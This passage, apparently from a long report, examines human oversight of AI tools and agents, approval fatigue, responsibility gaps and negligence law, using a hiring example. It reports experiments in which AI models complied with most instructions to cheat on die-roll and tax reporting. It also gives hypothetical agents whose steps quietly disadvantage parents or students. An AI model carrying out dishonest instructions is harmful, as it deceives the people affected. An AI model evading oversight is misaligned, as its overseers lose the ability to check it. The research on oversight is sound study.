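Judges do override the scores, but their overrides do not necessarily correct errors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found little evidence on when overrides improve decisions. A judge may override a score because of relevant information that the tool lacks, such as whether the defendant has shown remorse, or because the judge is tired or reacting to the defendant's manner. The court record may look the same in either case. Grimon and Mills cite earlier research in which people overrode algorithms in ways that reinforced existing biases.

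Researchers also have trouble establishing who was right, because nobody finds out whether a detained defendant would have committed a crime if released.

Judges have room to improve on the tools. One common measure of a risk score's accuracy runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction, and a review of six pretrial tools found values between 0.64 and 0.73. The Colorado score's value was only 0.76, so high algorithmic accuracy does not explain that trial's success.

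### Why some overseers do better

None of these experiments isolated the factors that make oversight good. The Colorado teams had several advantages at once, so comparing them with other studies can only suggest which ones mattered.

The most convincing explanation is that they had information the algorithm lacked. They knew the current allegation, whereas the professionals in the European hiring study saw only what the AI had already graded. Recchia and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people using a chatbot answered questions better than people or the chatbot did alone. Much of the gain probably came from people answering the questions they already knew and deferring to the chatbot on the rest, an advantage that shrinks as models learn more.

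An organisation can preserve such an advantage by keeping some information out of the system. The Colorado agency deliberately gave its algorithm a narrow set of inputs, and Grimon and Mills suggest that such limits could be essential where people make the final decision. The score may be less accurate as a result. In the hiring example, a recruiter who only rereads the CV and answers that the tool has processed has little to add, but might add quite a lot by also telephoning the applicant.

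People also need to know what the system leaves out. At the end of the trial, the Colorado supervisors could still correctly explain that the score summarised a family's history and did not cover every risk, although they had never received explanations of individual scores. The European professionals got a breakdown of every grade and a warning about discrimination, and neither helped much. A worker who knows that a score leaves out the latest allegation knows to examine that allegation, but a recruiter can't work out which of two applicants is better just from knowing that a model is biased against women.

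Group discussion may have helped, since the Colorado workers had to persuade one another before they could act. Larger teams improved fairness more on some measures. But the researchers did not assign team sizes at random, and they had no comparison group of workers who decided alone.

The evidence on whether more time helps overseers catch errors is mixed. The participants who copied the biased hiring recommendations had four minutes for five CVs, while a quarter of the Colorado discussions lasted 15 minutes or more. In the emissions experiment, slower workers were more accurate once Beck and colleagues controlled for other factors, but the simple correlation between speed and accuracy was close to zero.

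Extra time can make people more confident in a mistake. When Recchia and colleagues let participants research GPT-4's answers online, the participants became more confident in those answers, including the wrong ones. In another experiment, participants who read arguments for both possible answers did better on questions the model had got wrong, but not overall. A recruiter with ten spare minutes might therefore do better to look for reasons to interview a low-scoring applicant than to try to confirm the score.

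Feedback has the least direct support. The European professionals complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the AI's had been right, and EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. This is sensible, but none of these experiments tested it. Even the Colorado teams worked without much of this information. For the study, the researchers obtained hospital records that eventually showed which uninvestigated children had come to harm, but the teams did not see the children's medical histories when they made their decisions.

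## Can people oversee AI agents that do hours of work on their own?

The overseers in those experiments mostly judged one output at a time, such as a score or a diagnosis. An AI agent works through many steps towards a goal, choosing what to do next and using tools such as email, calendars and databases. Suppose the supermarket chain replaces its scoring tool with an agent and tells it to fill 40 shop jobs. The agent reads the applications, emails people about missing documents, compares candidates, books interviews and sends rejections.

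### More steps than anyone can check

If the agent takes 20 actions for each of 1,000 applicants, a recruiter who spends ten seconds checking each action would need more than 55 hours to check all 20,000. Reading every application for three minutes would take less time, 50 hours.

Some harm will also happen before a person checks the agent's work. If the agent wrongly closes a job application as a duplicate, the applicant may miss out on the job before anyone opens the log.

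Other errors don't show up in any single step. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It has a good reason for every meeting it declines, such as a calendar clash. But over a week the refusals fall disproportionately on students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The leader might have approved each refusal and still object to the pattern. The hiring agent could similarly disadvantage parents by offering every interview at nine in the morning, when many of them are taking children to school. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information a person needs to judge an action may not be in the action itself.

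Agents can also take on longer tasks than before. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that in tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, public models now have an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. That length doubles about every 3.6 months. The doubling time seems reliable, but ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that errors in the human timings could shift the estimated hours by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The tasks are also largely software work with checkable answers. Models remain weaker where the work needs judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so the figure can't be applied directly to hiring.

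Someone reviewing a 27-hour task has to check more than three working days of work, and the agent fails at tasks of that length about half the time. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work, each task needs 2.7 hours of review. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes running three or four agent sessions at once. Reviewing four 27-hour tasks would take nearly 11 hours, and the agents may finish them much faster.

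### Does overseeing agents wear out the overseer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that developers have designed agents in ways that make oversight harder, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say agents present users with a mass of plans, tool calls and permission requests, and users have to work out which ones matter while trying to get their own job done. After enough requests, users develop approval fatigue, meaning they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

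The second half of the argument is that overseers can lose their skills. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as machines do more, leaving them least prepared when a machine fails. A recruiter who hasn't compared applicants unaided for two years may struggle to notice that an agent is comparing them badly. Mitchell and colleagues add that weakened oversight could also make the agents worse. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, tired overseers will reward agents for confident summaries that are easy to skim.

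The evidence that using AI erodes people's skills is limited. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2025 observational study of skill loss among doctors exposed to AI in colonoscopies, but because the doctors weren't randomly assigned to use AI, something else may explain a decline. They also cite what they call initial evidence that people who write essays with a language model show less brain connectivity. But writing an essay is a different task from overseeing an agent, and brain connectivity doesn't measure how well someone catches errors.

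Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Most never actively followed an agent's reasoning while it worked. Many judged the result partly by the agent's plan, assuming the agent had followed it. One developer tried to make a very small change, something like a font size, and spent quite a while working out how the code worked because the agent had written it.

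That developer had stopped following the work but had not necessarily lost any skill. The interviews covered only 17 developers, 12 of whom worked for the researchers' own company, and Passi is an author of both papers. None of these studies measured whether people who oversee agents get worse at catching errors over time. Skill loss among overseers is plausible, but there is better evidence that they stop following the work.

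To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a plan is under way. This explains why adapting is harder, but doesn't show that people can't do it. Some of the developers already split work into small pieces that they could test separately, and one read every line of code destined for a larger system. Both habits reduce the amount of work that the agent saves.

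Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations and logs would help but would not solve the problem, because overseers may be too tired or out of practice to use them. They want employers to plant known errors in agents' output, rotate people between tasks, group related actions for review and have staff regularly do the work without AI. The supermarket chain, for example, might have its recruiters handle every tenth vacancy unaided. They warn that measuring overseers' attention is also a form of workplace surveillance, and they call for more research on how well such measures work.

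### How often people approve without reading

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the most detailed figures. Users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97 per cent of its requests for permission. Most requests are probably harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove that users aren't reading them. Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one request per session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

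Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most human approvals with an automated check. The testers were also working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. But even if real users rejected dangerous commands three times as often after 50 requests, they would still approve about 85 per cent of them.

People do seem to read some of what agents show them. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, although many may be asking for something different rather than trying to prevent harm.

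Poorly designed approval requests are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the action would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

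All of this evidence comes from programming, and recruiters or benefits officers may behave differently. But the ICO's report describes hiring managers who only glanced at low-scoring candidates, which suggests that programmers are not unusual.

### Setting limits before the agent acts

Baum and colleagues propose that people do much of their oversight work before the agent starts, which they call anticipatory oversight. A person writes a "normative agenda", a document with four kinds of content that sets out the conditions under which the agent may work.

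| Content | What the supermarket chain might write |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Fill 40 shop jobs with people who can do the work |
| Authorisation boundaries | Book interviews, but never send a rejection without approval |
| Considerations | Don't count time spent caring for a relative against anyone |
| Escalation triggers | Stop and ask if a CV is unreadable, or if one group's interview rate falls sharply |

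The agent then works within these limits. Afterwards the person reads its records, looks for patterns and revises the agenda. The research leader might discover from a week of declined meetings that students should have had priority, a rule that had seemed too obvious to write down. The person knows the rules and the overall pattern, and decides what the agent may do, but doesn't know about most individual steps unless a trigger flags them.

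An early test of a simpler version was discouraging. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants set rules for which kinds of action an agent could take always, never or only after asking. Their rules blocked less overreach than a conventional human-in-the-loop arrangement. But only 15 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead ran automatically, and users approved the other 133 when the agent asked. The participants also had to write general rules without knowing which cases would come up, whereas Baum and colleagues expect people to revise their rules after seeing what happens.

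Baum and colleagues argue that anticipatory oversight is compatible with the duty of effective oversight in Article 14 of the AI Act. Inspecting the records would help overseers monitor the system, and the triggers would give them chances to override or stop it. This works only if the agent reliably follows the agenda, its records are readable and changes take effect quickly. They think current agents probably don't meet these requirements, and that organisations should postpone high-risk uses until agents do. They leave open whether the law would require this delay.

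They also concede that the method could create an illusion of control. The chain could have a long agenda and a folder of signed inspection reports that change nothing the agent does. Under the ICO's draft guidance, a rejection wouldn't count as a human decision just because people had written good rules.

### Using human attention more selectively

An organisation could require human approval only before steps that are hard to undo. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system that assesses how reversible each action is and how much damage it could do, then blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. The hiring agent could draft a rejection on its own but would need the recruiter's approval before sending it.

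The recruiter then knows what the agent is about to do and decides whether it should. They may not know why, since a bare "Allow this action?" leaves users "essentially guessing", according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). If the request came with the application and the agent's reasons, and the recruiter had time to read them, this approval step could satisfy both Article 14 and the rules on solely automated decisions. But with 1,000 applicants for 40 jobs, the recruiter is again approving hundreds of rejections.

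Sorting actions by reversibility can also miss the step that matters most. Ranking an applicant 900th is easy to undo, so the system would let it through, but the ranking may determine whether anyone reads the application.

Sampling works better for finding patterns. A reviewer could pick applications at random and follow each from arrival to outcome, rather than check isolated actions. If the agent mishandles 100 of the 1,000 applications, a random sample of 100 will almost certainly include some of them. If it mishandles only ten, the sample will miss all of them about a third of the time. The reviewer learns roughly how often the agent goes wrong and can have it changed, but doesn't decide anything about the other 900 people. Sampling can therefore support the monitoring that Article 14 requires, but on its own it doesn't let anyone correct a rejection outside the sample.

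Software can also choose which cases a person sees. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 per cent. The testers refused only six that it would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total to 943. This is a strong argument for not asking people to review routine requests.

A dangerous command is easier to define than an unfair rejection, though, and a second AI system may miss the same problems as the first. The human sees only the flagged cases, so the software decides the rest. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that commercial agents often make users choose between frequent permission requests and an AI reviewer they may have little or no control over. For the hiring agent, the chain would at least need to set the criteria for flagging and regularly check a sample of the unflagged cases. Article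 14 requires oversight by people, so an AI check could help the recruiter but not replace them. Anthropic itself still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live computer systems.

### What the person who approved the plan can answer for

A recruiter who approves the agent's plan can explain that plan, but usually can't explain why the agent preferred one applicant to another at a step the recruiter never saw. The plan may not help, because agents don't always follow their plans. Under the conditions for effective oversight described earlier, the recruiter had some power over the agent but knew too little about that step to be fairly blamed for it.

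Baum and colleagues think the person who set the agent's limits should still have to answer for the result, which they call strict moral answerability. That person owes an explanation for any harm their role required them to guard against, even if they did nothing wrong, because they had the chance to take precautions. Whether the person also deserves blame depends on the explanation. They may deserve it if they wrote careless limits or never read the records, but not if they could not reasonably have foreseen the problem. If the agent ignored sound limits, the provider has to answer for that, and the provider and the person who set the limits can both be fully answerable for the same harm.

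Baum and colleagues consider only a single person supervising an agent. They leave out cases where several people share the oversight or an institution is in charge, as at most employers, banks and public agencies. At the supermarket chain, the software company might supply the default limits, the personnel director might loosen them to save time, and the recruiter might approve the plan. An applicant who asked the recruiter about a rejection would be talking to someone who had set none of the limits and seen almost none of the agent's steps.

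## How can automation leave nobody responsible?

The problem of finding someone to answer for a rejected application is older than AI. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to say who is morally responsible.

People usually blame whoever is at the top, or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thinks both distort the idea of responsibility. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) observes that a leader who "takes responsibility" rarely suffers much for it, and that the gesture often ends the search for the people who made the mistakes. Blaming only the organisation makes its members all equally guilty or all innocent, whatever each of them did.

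Thompson would rather examine individuals, and holds them responsible for an outcome to the extent that they helped cause it and did not act under compulsion or in ignorance. At the supermarket chain, everyone has an excuse. The engineer who trained the tool on past hires didn't know that the chain would use it for shop jobs. The product manager assumed that a recruiter would read every application. The personnel director trusted the software company's tests, and the recruiter had only thirty seconds for each application.

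Some of these excuses fail when the question is narrower. Perhaps nobody is responsible for "the unfair treatment of carers", but somebody decided not to test how career gaps affected the scores. Ignorance is also a poor excuse for a common kind of failure. The director could have foreseen that recruiters with thirty seconds would stop reading, though not that this particular applicant would be rejected.

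Even so, the harm can be much larger than the faults behind it. If 200 employers use the tool, one engineer's careless afternoon might deprive thousands of people of an interview, and it would be unfair to blame the engineer in proportion to that harm. Thompson therefore proposes appointing "overseers" to monitor how an organisation is set up and to change it or recommend changes, so that everyone knows whom to blame if the overseers fail to do so. Thompson admits that it is ironic to solve a problem of many hands by adding more. A recruiter who has no say over the hourly quota could not do this job.

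### What computers add

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed "many hands" as one of four barriers to accountability in societies that rely on computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, updated the argument for machine learning.

Software lengthens the decision chain. Different teams write different modules, which depend on other companies' software and on hardware that can also fail. Machine learning lengthens the chain further, because developers often start from a model that a large technology company has already trained. If the hiring tool contains such a model, the model's engineers designed it for many purposes and may never have thought about CVs. If someone complains, they can say they never meant it for hiring, and the software company can say nobody warned it.

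Developers can also excuse errors as bugs that users have to expect. Cooper and colleagues think this excuse has become more plausible since 1996. A statistical model always makes some mistakes, and developers would be suspicious of one that scored 100 per cent in testing. So if a skin cancer detector with an accuracy of 94 per cent gives a patient the wrong result, the developer can say that some errors were inevitable. But someone decided that 94 per cent was good enough to sell, and someone at the hospital decided that it was good enough to use, so the patient can fairly ask both of them to explain their decisions.

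People also blame the computer itself. When a recruiter tells an applicant that "the system" turned them down, the applicant has an explanation, and people who have one explanation tend to stop looking for others. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming a shooting on the bullet, which causes the injury but has no intentions.

The remaining barrier is that software companies own and profit from their products but use licence terms to deny responsibility for what the products do. Cooper and colleagues regard all four barriers as results of how companies make and sell software, not as essential features of computing, so better practices and laws could weaken them.

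### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, made a stronger claim. Many hands make it difficult to find the responsible person, but Matthias argued that with some machines there isn't one. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely between suitable actions.
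2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. The manual tells the operator how the machine will behave, so the operator is responsible when it behaves that way and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it operates, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict its behaviour well enough to control it.
4. Therefore neither of them is responsible for what it does as a result, and nor is anyone else.

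In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. Unless society stops using such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, it has to find a way to deal with harm for which nobody is responsible.

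In a footnote about a machine that diagnoses lung cancer, Matthias rejects the obvious solution of having a human expert check each result and take responsibility for it. The developers intended the machine for places with no experienced pathologist, and if every machine could have an expert to control it, "nobody would need the machine in the first place". Matthias adds that people can't supervise a machine that has more information than they do, or one that works too fast for them.

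The footnote doesn't fully apply to the supermarket chain, whose recruiters could read the applications. But careful checking would use up much of the time that the tool saves, as calculated earlier.

The third premise may not fit the hiring tool either. If the software company trains and tests the tool and then leaves it unchanged, the company can find out before the sale how the tool treats career gaps. The company may still be unable to explain why one applicant scored 34 and another 50, but that is a much smaller loss of knowledge than Matthias describes.

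Matthias also thinks that knowing how often a machine goes wrong doesn't settle whether its manufacturer is responsible, because an error rate doesn't rule out errors. This seems to dismiss the statistic too quickly. A company that knows its tool wrongly rejects 5 per cent of applicants has knowingly exposed every applicant to that risk, even if it can't tell in advance which ones will be wrongly rejected. Matthias comes close to accepting this in another footnote, conceding that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling the system without proper warnings.

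### Four kinds of gap

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four kinds of responsibility, any of which can be missing. They think Matthias described only a gap in culpability. Their account of public accountability concerns public bodies, so the table gives a hypothetical example of a city council using the same hiring tool.

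| Kind of responsibility | What it involves | How a gap could open in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for wrongdoing because of what one intended, knew or controlled | Everyone in the decision chain has a fair excuse for their part in an unfair rejection |
| Moral accountability | Explaining one's reasons to other people | A store manager asks why nobody with a career gap reached the interviews, and the recruiter doesn't know |
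| Public accountability | Explaining official decisions to a forum that can question and judge them | Councillors ask how the tool ranks applicants, and the software company keeps its method secret |
| Active responsibility | Looking ahead and preventing harm | The engineer thinks that fairness is the employer's job, and the employer thinks that it is the engineer's |

Some of these gaps can arise without machine learning. Large bureaucracies produced gaps in culpability long before AI. Gaps in public accountability often open when a government moves decisions from caseworkers to programmers and data analysts, whom citizens can't meet. Many of these specialists work for private contractors that don't answer to voters.

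Closing one gap may leave the others open. Software that explained each score would help the recruiter answer the store manager, but the explanation might come too late for anyone to prevent the harm. It might also show that nobody was to blame. Conversely, a director who knowingly deploys an unpredictable tool may deserve blame even if nobody can explain its scores. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make this point about a military commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable weapon system.

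A gap in culpability can also create a gap in active responsibility, because people who can always avoid blame have less reason to prevent harm. Angry victims may also look for a scapegoat, which is one way a human operator can end up in a moral crumple zone.

### Do these gaps really exist?

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a special responsibility gap. People design, program and use these systems, and others can hold them to account afterwards. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the reasoning that there is no gap whether or not people can trace the harm to someone. If they can, that person is responsible. If they can't, and a machine isn't a fitting target for blame, it is a mistake to demand that somebody be responsible.

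The chain chose to use the tool, and somebody there should be able to defend that choice, but this doesn't settle how much of the harm each person should answer for. *Mele's Digital Zygote* (2025) asks how measures against designers could match the harm a neural network caused, given how opaque such networks are. An applicant whom the chain has treated unfairly will get little comfort from learning that it is a mistake to look for someone to blame.

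*Find the Gap* (2024) agrees with Tigard that people manage to hold one another responsible even though they often lack full knowledge and control. It objects that Tigard doesn't clearly explain what justifies this practice, and proposes that holding people responsible is justified because it helps them become more responsible. On this view, blaming the personnel director could be worthwhile if it made directors more careful. An employer might use the same argument to justify blaming its recruiters, but they can't be more careful if they have only thirty seconds to decide.

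Kiener (2025) argues that AI creates an abundance of responsible people rather than a responsibility gap. This may be true of moral responsibility, but it doesn't solve the applicant's practical problem, because eight people who are each partly responsible can refer a complaint to one another for months.

The philosophers Simpson and Müller, whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, offer another reply. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for AI if its developers made the risk of failure as low as technology allows and protected each person from undue risk. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in culpability are acceptable, but they worry that engineers would decide which ones. Society has had a long time to work out what reasonable care means for a bridge,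 but people still dispute what it means for AI.

Danaher goes further and welcomes some responsibility gaps. In the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, some doctors had too few ventilators and had to choose which patients got one. Danaher calls such choices tragic because even the best decision wrongs somebody. People cope by pretending there was no real conflict, by passing the choice to someone else, or by choosing and living with the guilt. A machine could take over the choice and ease the burden on people, but only if people accept that nobody is responsible for some of the results.

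Danaher claims only that this is sometimes good. In hiring, it might apply to a choice between two equally good applicants who both badly need the job. Turning someone down for having cared for a parent is not tragic in this sense, because the chain could have treated the applicant fairly. The argument therefore depends on somebody separating tragic choices from unfair ones, and employers would benefit from calling many of their decisions tragic. Somebody also has to decide how the machine chooses, so the burden may move to its designers. Danaher acknowledges that some designs make tragic choices harder to bear.

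### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci suggest that organisations could prevent many responsibility gaps by meeting the two conditions for meaningful human control that Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out in 2018.

*Tracking* requires the people, software and organisation together to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. The software doesn't have to understand those reasons, because a person can respond to them instead.

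*Tracing* requires that, for each relevant action of the system, at least one person involved in designing, developing or using it knows enough about what it can and can't do. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for the system's behaviour, and be able to fulfil that role.

The recruiter who confirms the score of 34 after thirty seconds doesn't help the chain meet the tracking condition. The chain wants people who can do the job, and two years of caring for a parent is no evidence that the applicant can't. The tool marks the applicant down for those two years anyway, and the recruiter has no time to notice. A recruiter who read the application and was free to invite the applicant could correct the mistake without changing the software.

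This recruiter doesn't meet the tracing condition either, but somebody else in the decision chain might.

| Person | Knows the tool's limits? | Understands the role and can fulfil it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter with thirty seconds | No | No, there is no time to act on any doubts |
| Engineer who tested the tool | Yes | No, the engineer has no say in how the chain uses it |
| Personnel director who never saw the tests | No | Yes, the director can change the quota or drop the tool |
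| Trained recruiter with the full application and enough time | Yes | Yes, for the applications they read |

If only the first three people are in the decision chain, together they have all the necessary knowledge and power, but none of them has both. This is the problem of many hands in a different form. Sending the engineer's test results to the director could fix it, even if the director never read an application, but adding another rushed recruiter would not.

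Like other theories of this kind, this one leaves open how much knowledge is "sufficient". Tracking also depends on whose reasons are relevant. The chain wants to fill the jobs quickly, while the applicant wants a careful reading. A tool that rejects people in seconds responds much better to the chain's reasons than to the applicant's. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci present the approach as an outline that needs further work.

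### Where a negligence claim can fail

Even when there is a suitable person to blame, a court will order them to pay only if the claim against them is proved. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, someone who sues for negligence generally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it by acting unreasonably, and caused them damage as a result. Each of these must be proved more likely than not.

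**Duty.** The applicant who scored 34 would probably fail to show that anyone owed them a duty of care. Courts are reluctant to recognise a duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss, such as lost wages, so rejected applicants usually rely on discrimination law instead. A medical claim is stronger on this point. Suppose a hospital uses a tool that marks scans as clear or suspicious, a doctor confirms each result, and both miss a patient's tumour. The hospital and the doctor owe the patient a duty of care, and the tool's developer probably does too. It is much less clear whether a company that supplied some of the training scans does.

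A missed tumour doesn't prove that anyone breached their duty of care. The developer can point to the tool's expected error rate, the hospital to the developer's tests, and the doctor to what other doctors do. The unpredictability of AI also makes it harder to say what a defendant should have foreseen. Courts don't have to accept a profession's own view of what is reasonable, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a trend away from relying on it exclusively in medical cases. But if everyone acted reasonably, even if they could have done slightly more, nobody breached their duty and the claim fails.

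**Causation.** Suppose the patient does prove two breaches. The developer carelessly used poor training data, which raised the share of tumours that the tool misses from 4 to 6 per cent. The hospital set an unreasonable workload, which reduced the share of those misses that doctors catch from 60 to 40 per cent. These invented figures have the following results for 1,000 patients with tumours:

| Who was careless | Tumours the tool misses | Misses the doctors catch | Tumours nobody finds |
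|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and hospital | 60 | 24 | 36 |
| Hospital only | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| Developer only | 60 | 36 | 24 |
| Nobody | 40 | 24 | 16 |

Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's breach. If the developer had been careful, 24 of the 36 tumours would still have been missed, so there is only a one-in-three chance that its carelessness made the difference for this patient. The same is true of the hospital. Neither chance meets the "more likely than not" standard, so the patient could lose against both.

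Without either breach, however, only 16 tumours would have been missed, so together the breaches account for 20 of the 36 cases, or 56 per cent. The patient would probably have been diagnosed if both organisations had been careful, but can't show that care by either one alone would probably have led to a diagnosis. A longer chain makes the problem worse, because each participant's share of the risk can be even smaller. Courts relax the usual test in some kinds of case, and lawmakers can use other liability rules to make such a claim viable.

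**Proof.** The patient would also need evidence for these figures, but the developer has the training records and the hospital has the workload data, and the patient may not know either exists. Courts sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself, but traditionally only if the defendant had exclusive control over whatever caused it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that the requirement of exclusive control hardly fits a system whose behaviour depends on manufacturers, programmers and users.

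### Does delegating to AI change how people behave?

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can escape blame will take less care. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) ran 13 experiments to test the related possibility that people cheat more when a machine does it for them.

In one experiment, 597 participants each saw ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for every point reported, so they could earn more by lying. The researchers randomly assigned them either to report the rolls themselves or to give a machine one of three kinds of instruction for reporting them.

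| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By telling the machine what to report for each number | About 75% |
| By choosing the data to train the machine | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment, with 801 participants, let people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were very similar.

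Participants cheated most when they could ask for profit without stating the lie. Employers can give hiring software similarly vague goals. A personnel director who would never write "reject parents" might ask a tool to favour people who will take few days off, and get much the same result.

However, people did not clearly ask for more dishonesty when they delegated to a machine than when they delegated to a person. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and AI agents, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no significant difference between the two. In a similar experiment on tax, people told AI agents to declare an average of 82.9 per cent of their income and human agents 85 per cent, a small but statistically significant difference.

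Human agents followed only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although they lost money by refusing. The AI models followed about 95 per cent of them in the die-roll task and about 60 per cent in the tax task. These models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) are now old, so current ones may behave differently. Adding an explicit ban on the particular lie to the user's instructions reduced cheating the most, but usually didn't stop all of it.

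An organisation that replaces a junior employee with software may lose someone who would have refused a bad instruction. If a manager told a clerk to throw away every application from people over 50, the clerk might object or tell somebody, and could later give evidence about who gave the order.

The experiments involved very small sums, at most 60 cents for ten die rolls. They also don't show that people cheated because they felt less responsible. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about their moral emotions in all four main studies, but found no clear pattern in the answers.

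## Who took the blame in real failures?

When automated systems have done harm, sometimes everyone in the decision chain has escaped blame, and sometimes the person nearest to the machine has taken nearly all of it. In the best-known cases, the nearest person has tended to be blamed for sudden accidents, while harm that built up slowly through official paperwork went on for years before anyone answered for it. A few famous cases can't prove a rule, but the difference has a plausible explanation.

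### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the operator of an automated system can end up protecting the machine instead, taking the blame for a failure they had little control over so that people keep trusting the machine.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe and had kept the reactor running. Less than two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed it primarily on "human error" in a front-page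 headline.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it. The plane tilted so steeply that the computer treated its sensor readings as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Airbus had already begun to replace this type of sensor, but not yet on this plane. American news coverage focused on the pilots.

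Elish traces part of the problem to certification. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. An autopilot that hands over control in an emergency therefore counts as having worked correctly, which leaves the pilot as the only part of the system that can have failed.

Not every failure of automation creates a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25 radiation machine led to massive overdoses in six known accidents. The screen indicated to technicians that the machine had not delivered a dose, so they gave another. By the time the public learned of the accidents, almost two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians largely escaped blame.

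Elish infers from this contrast that a moral crumple zone is likely when the accident is sudden and widely publicized before anyone has investigated it, when the operator can see that something is wrong but lacks the information or the power to fix it, and when the machine does what its designers intended, so nobody finds an obvious defect.

The operators in both of Elish's main examples did make mistakes. The idea can still apply to them, but only if their share of the blame exceeded their share of control, which is hard to measure. Elish was also writing about public perceptions, not legal liability.

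### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to bicycle to "other", and each time it discarded her previous positions. It also could not predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk.

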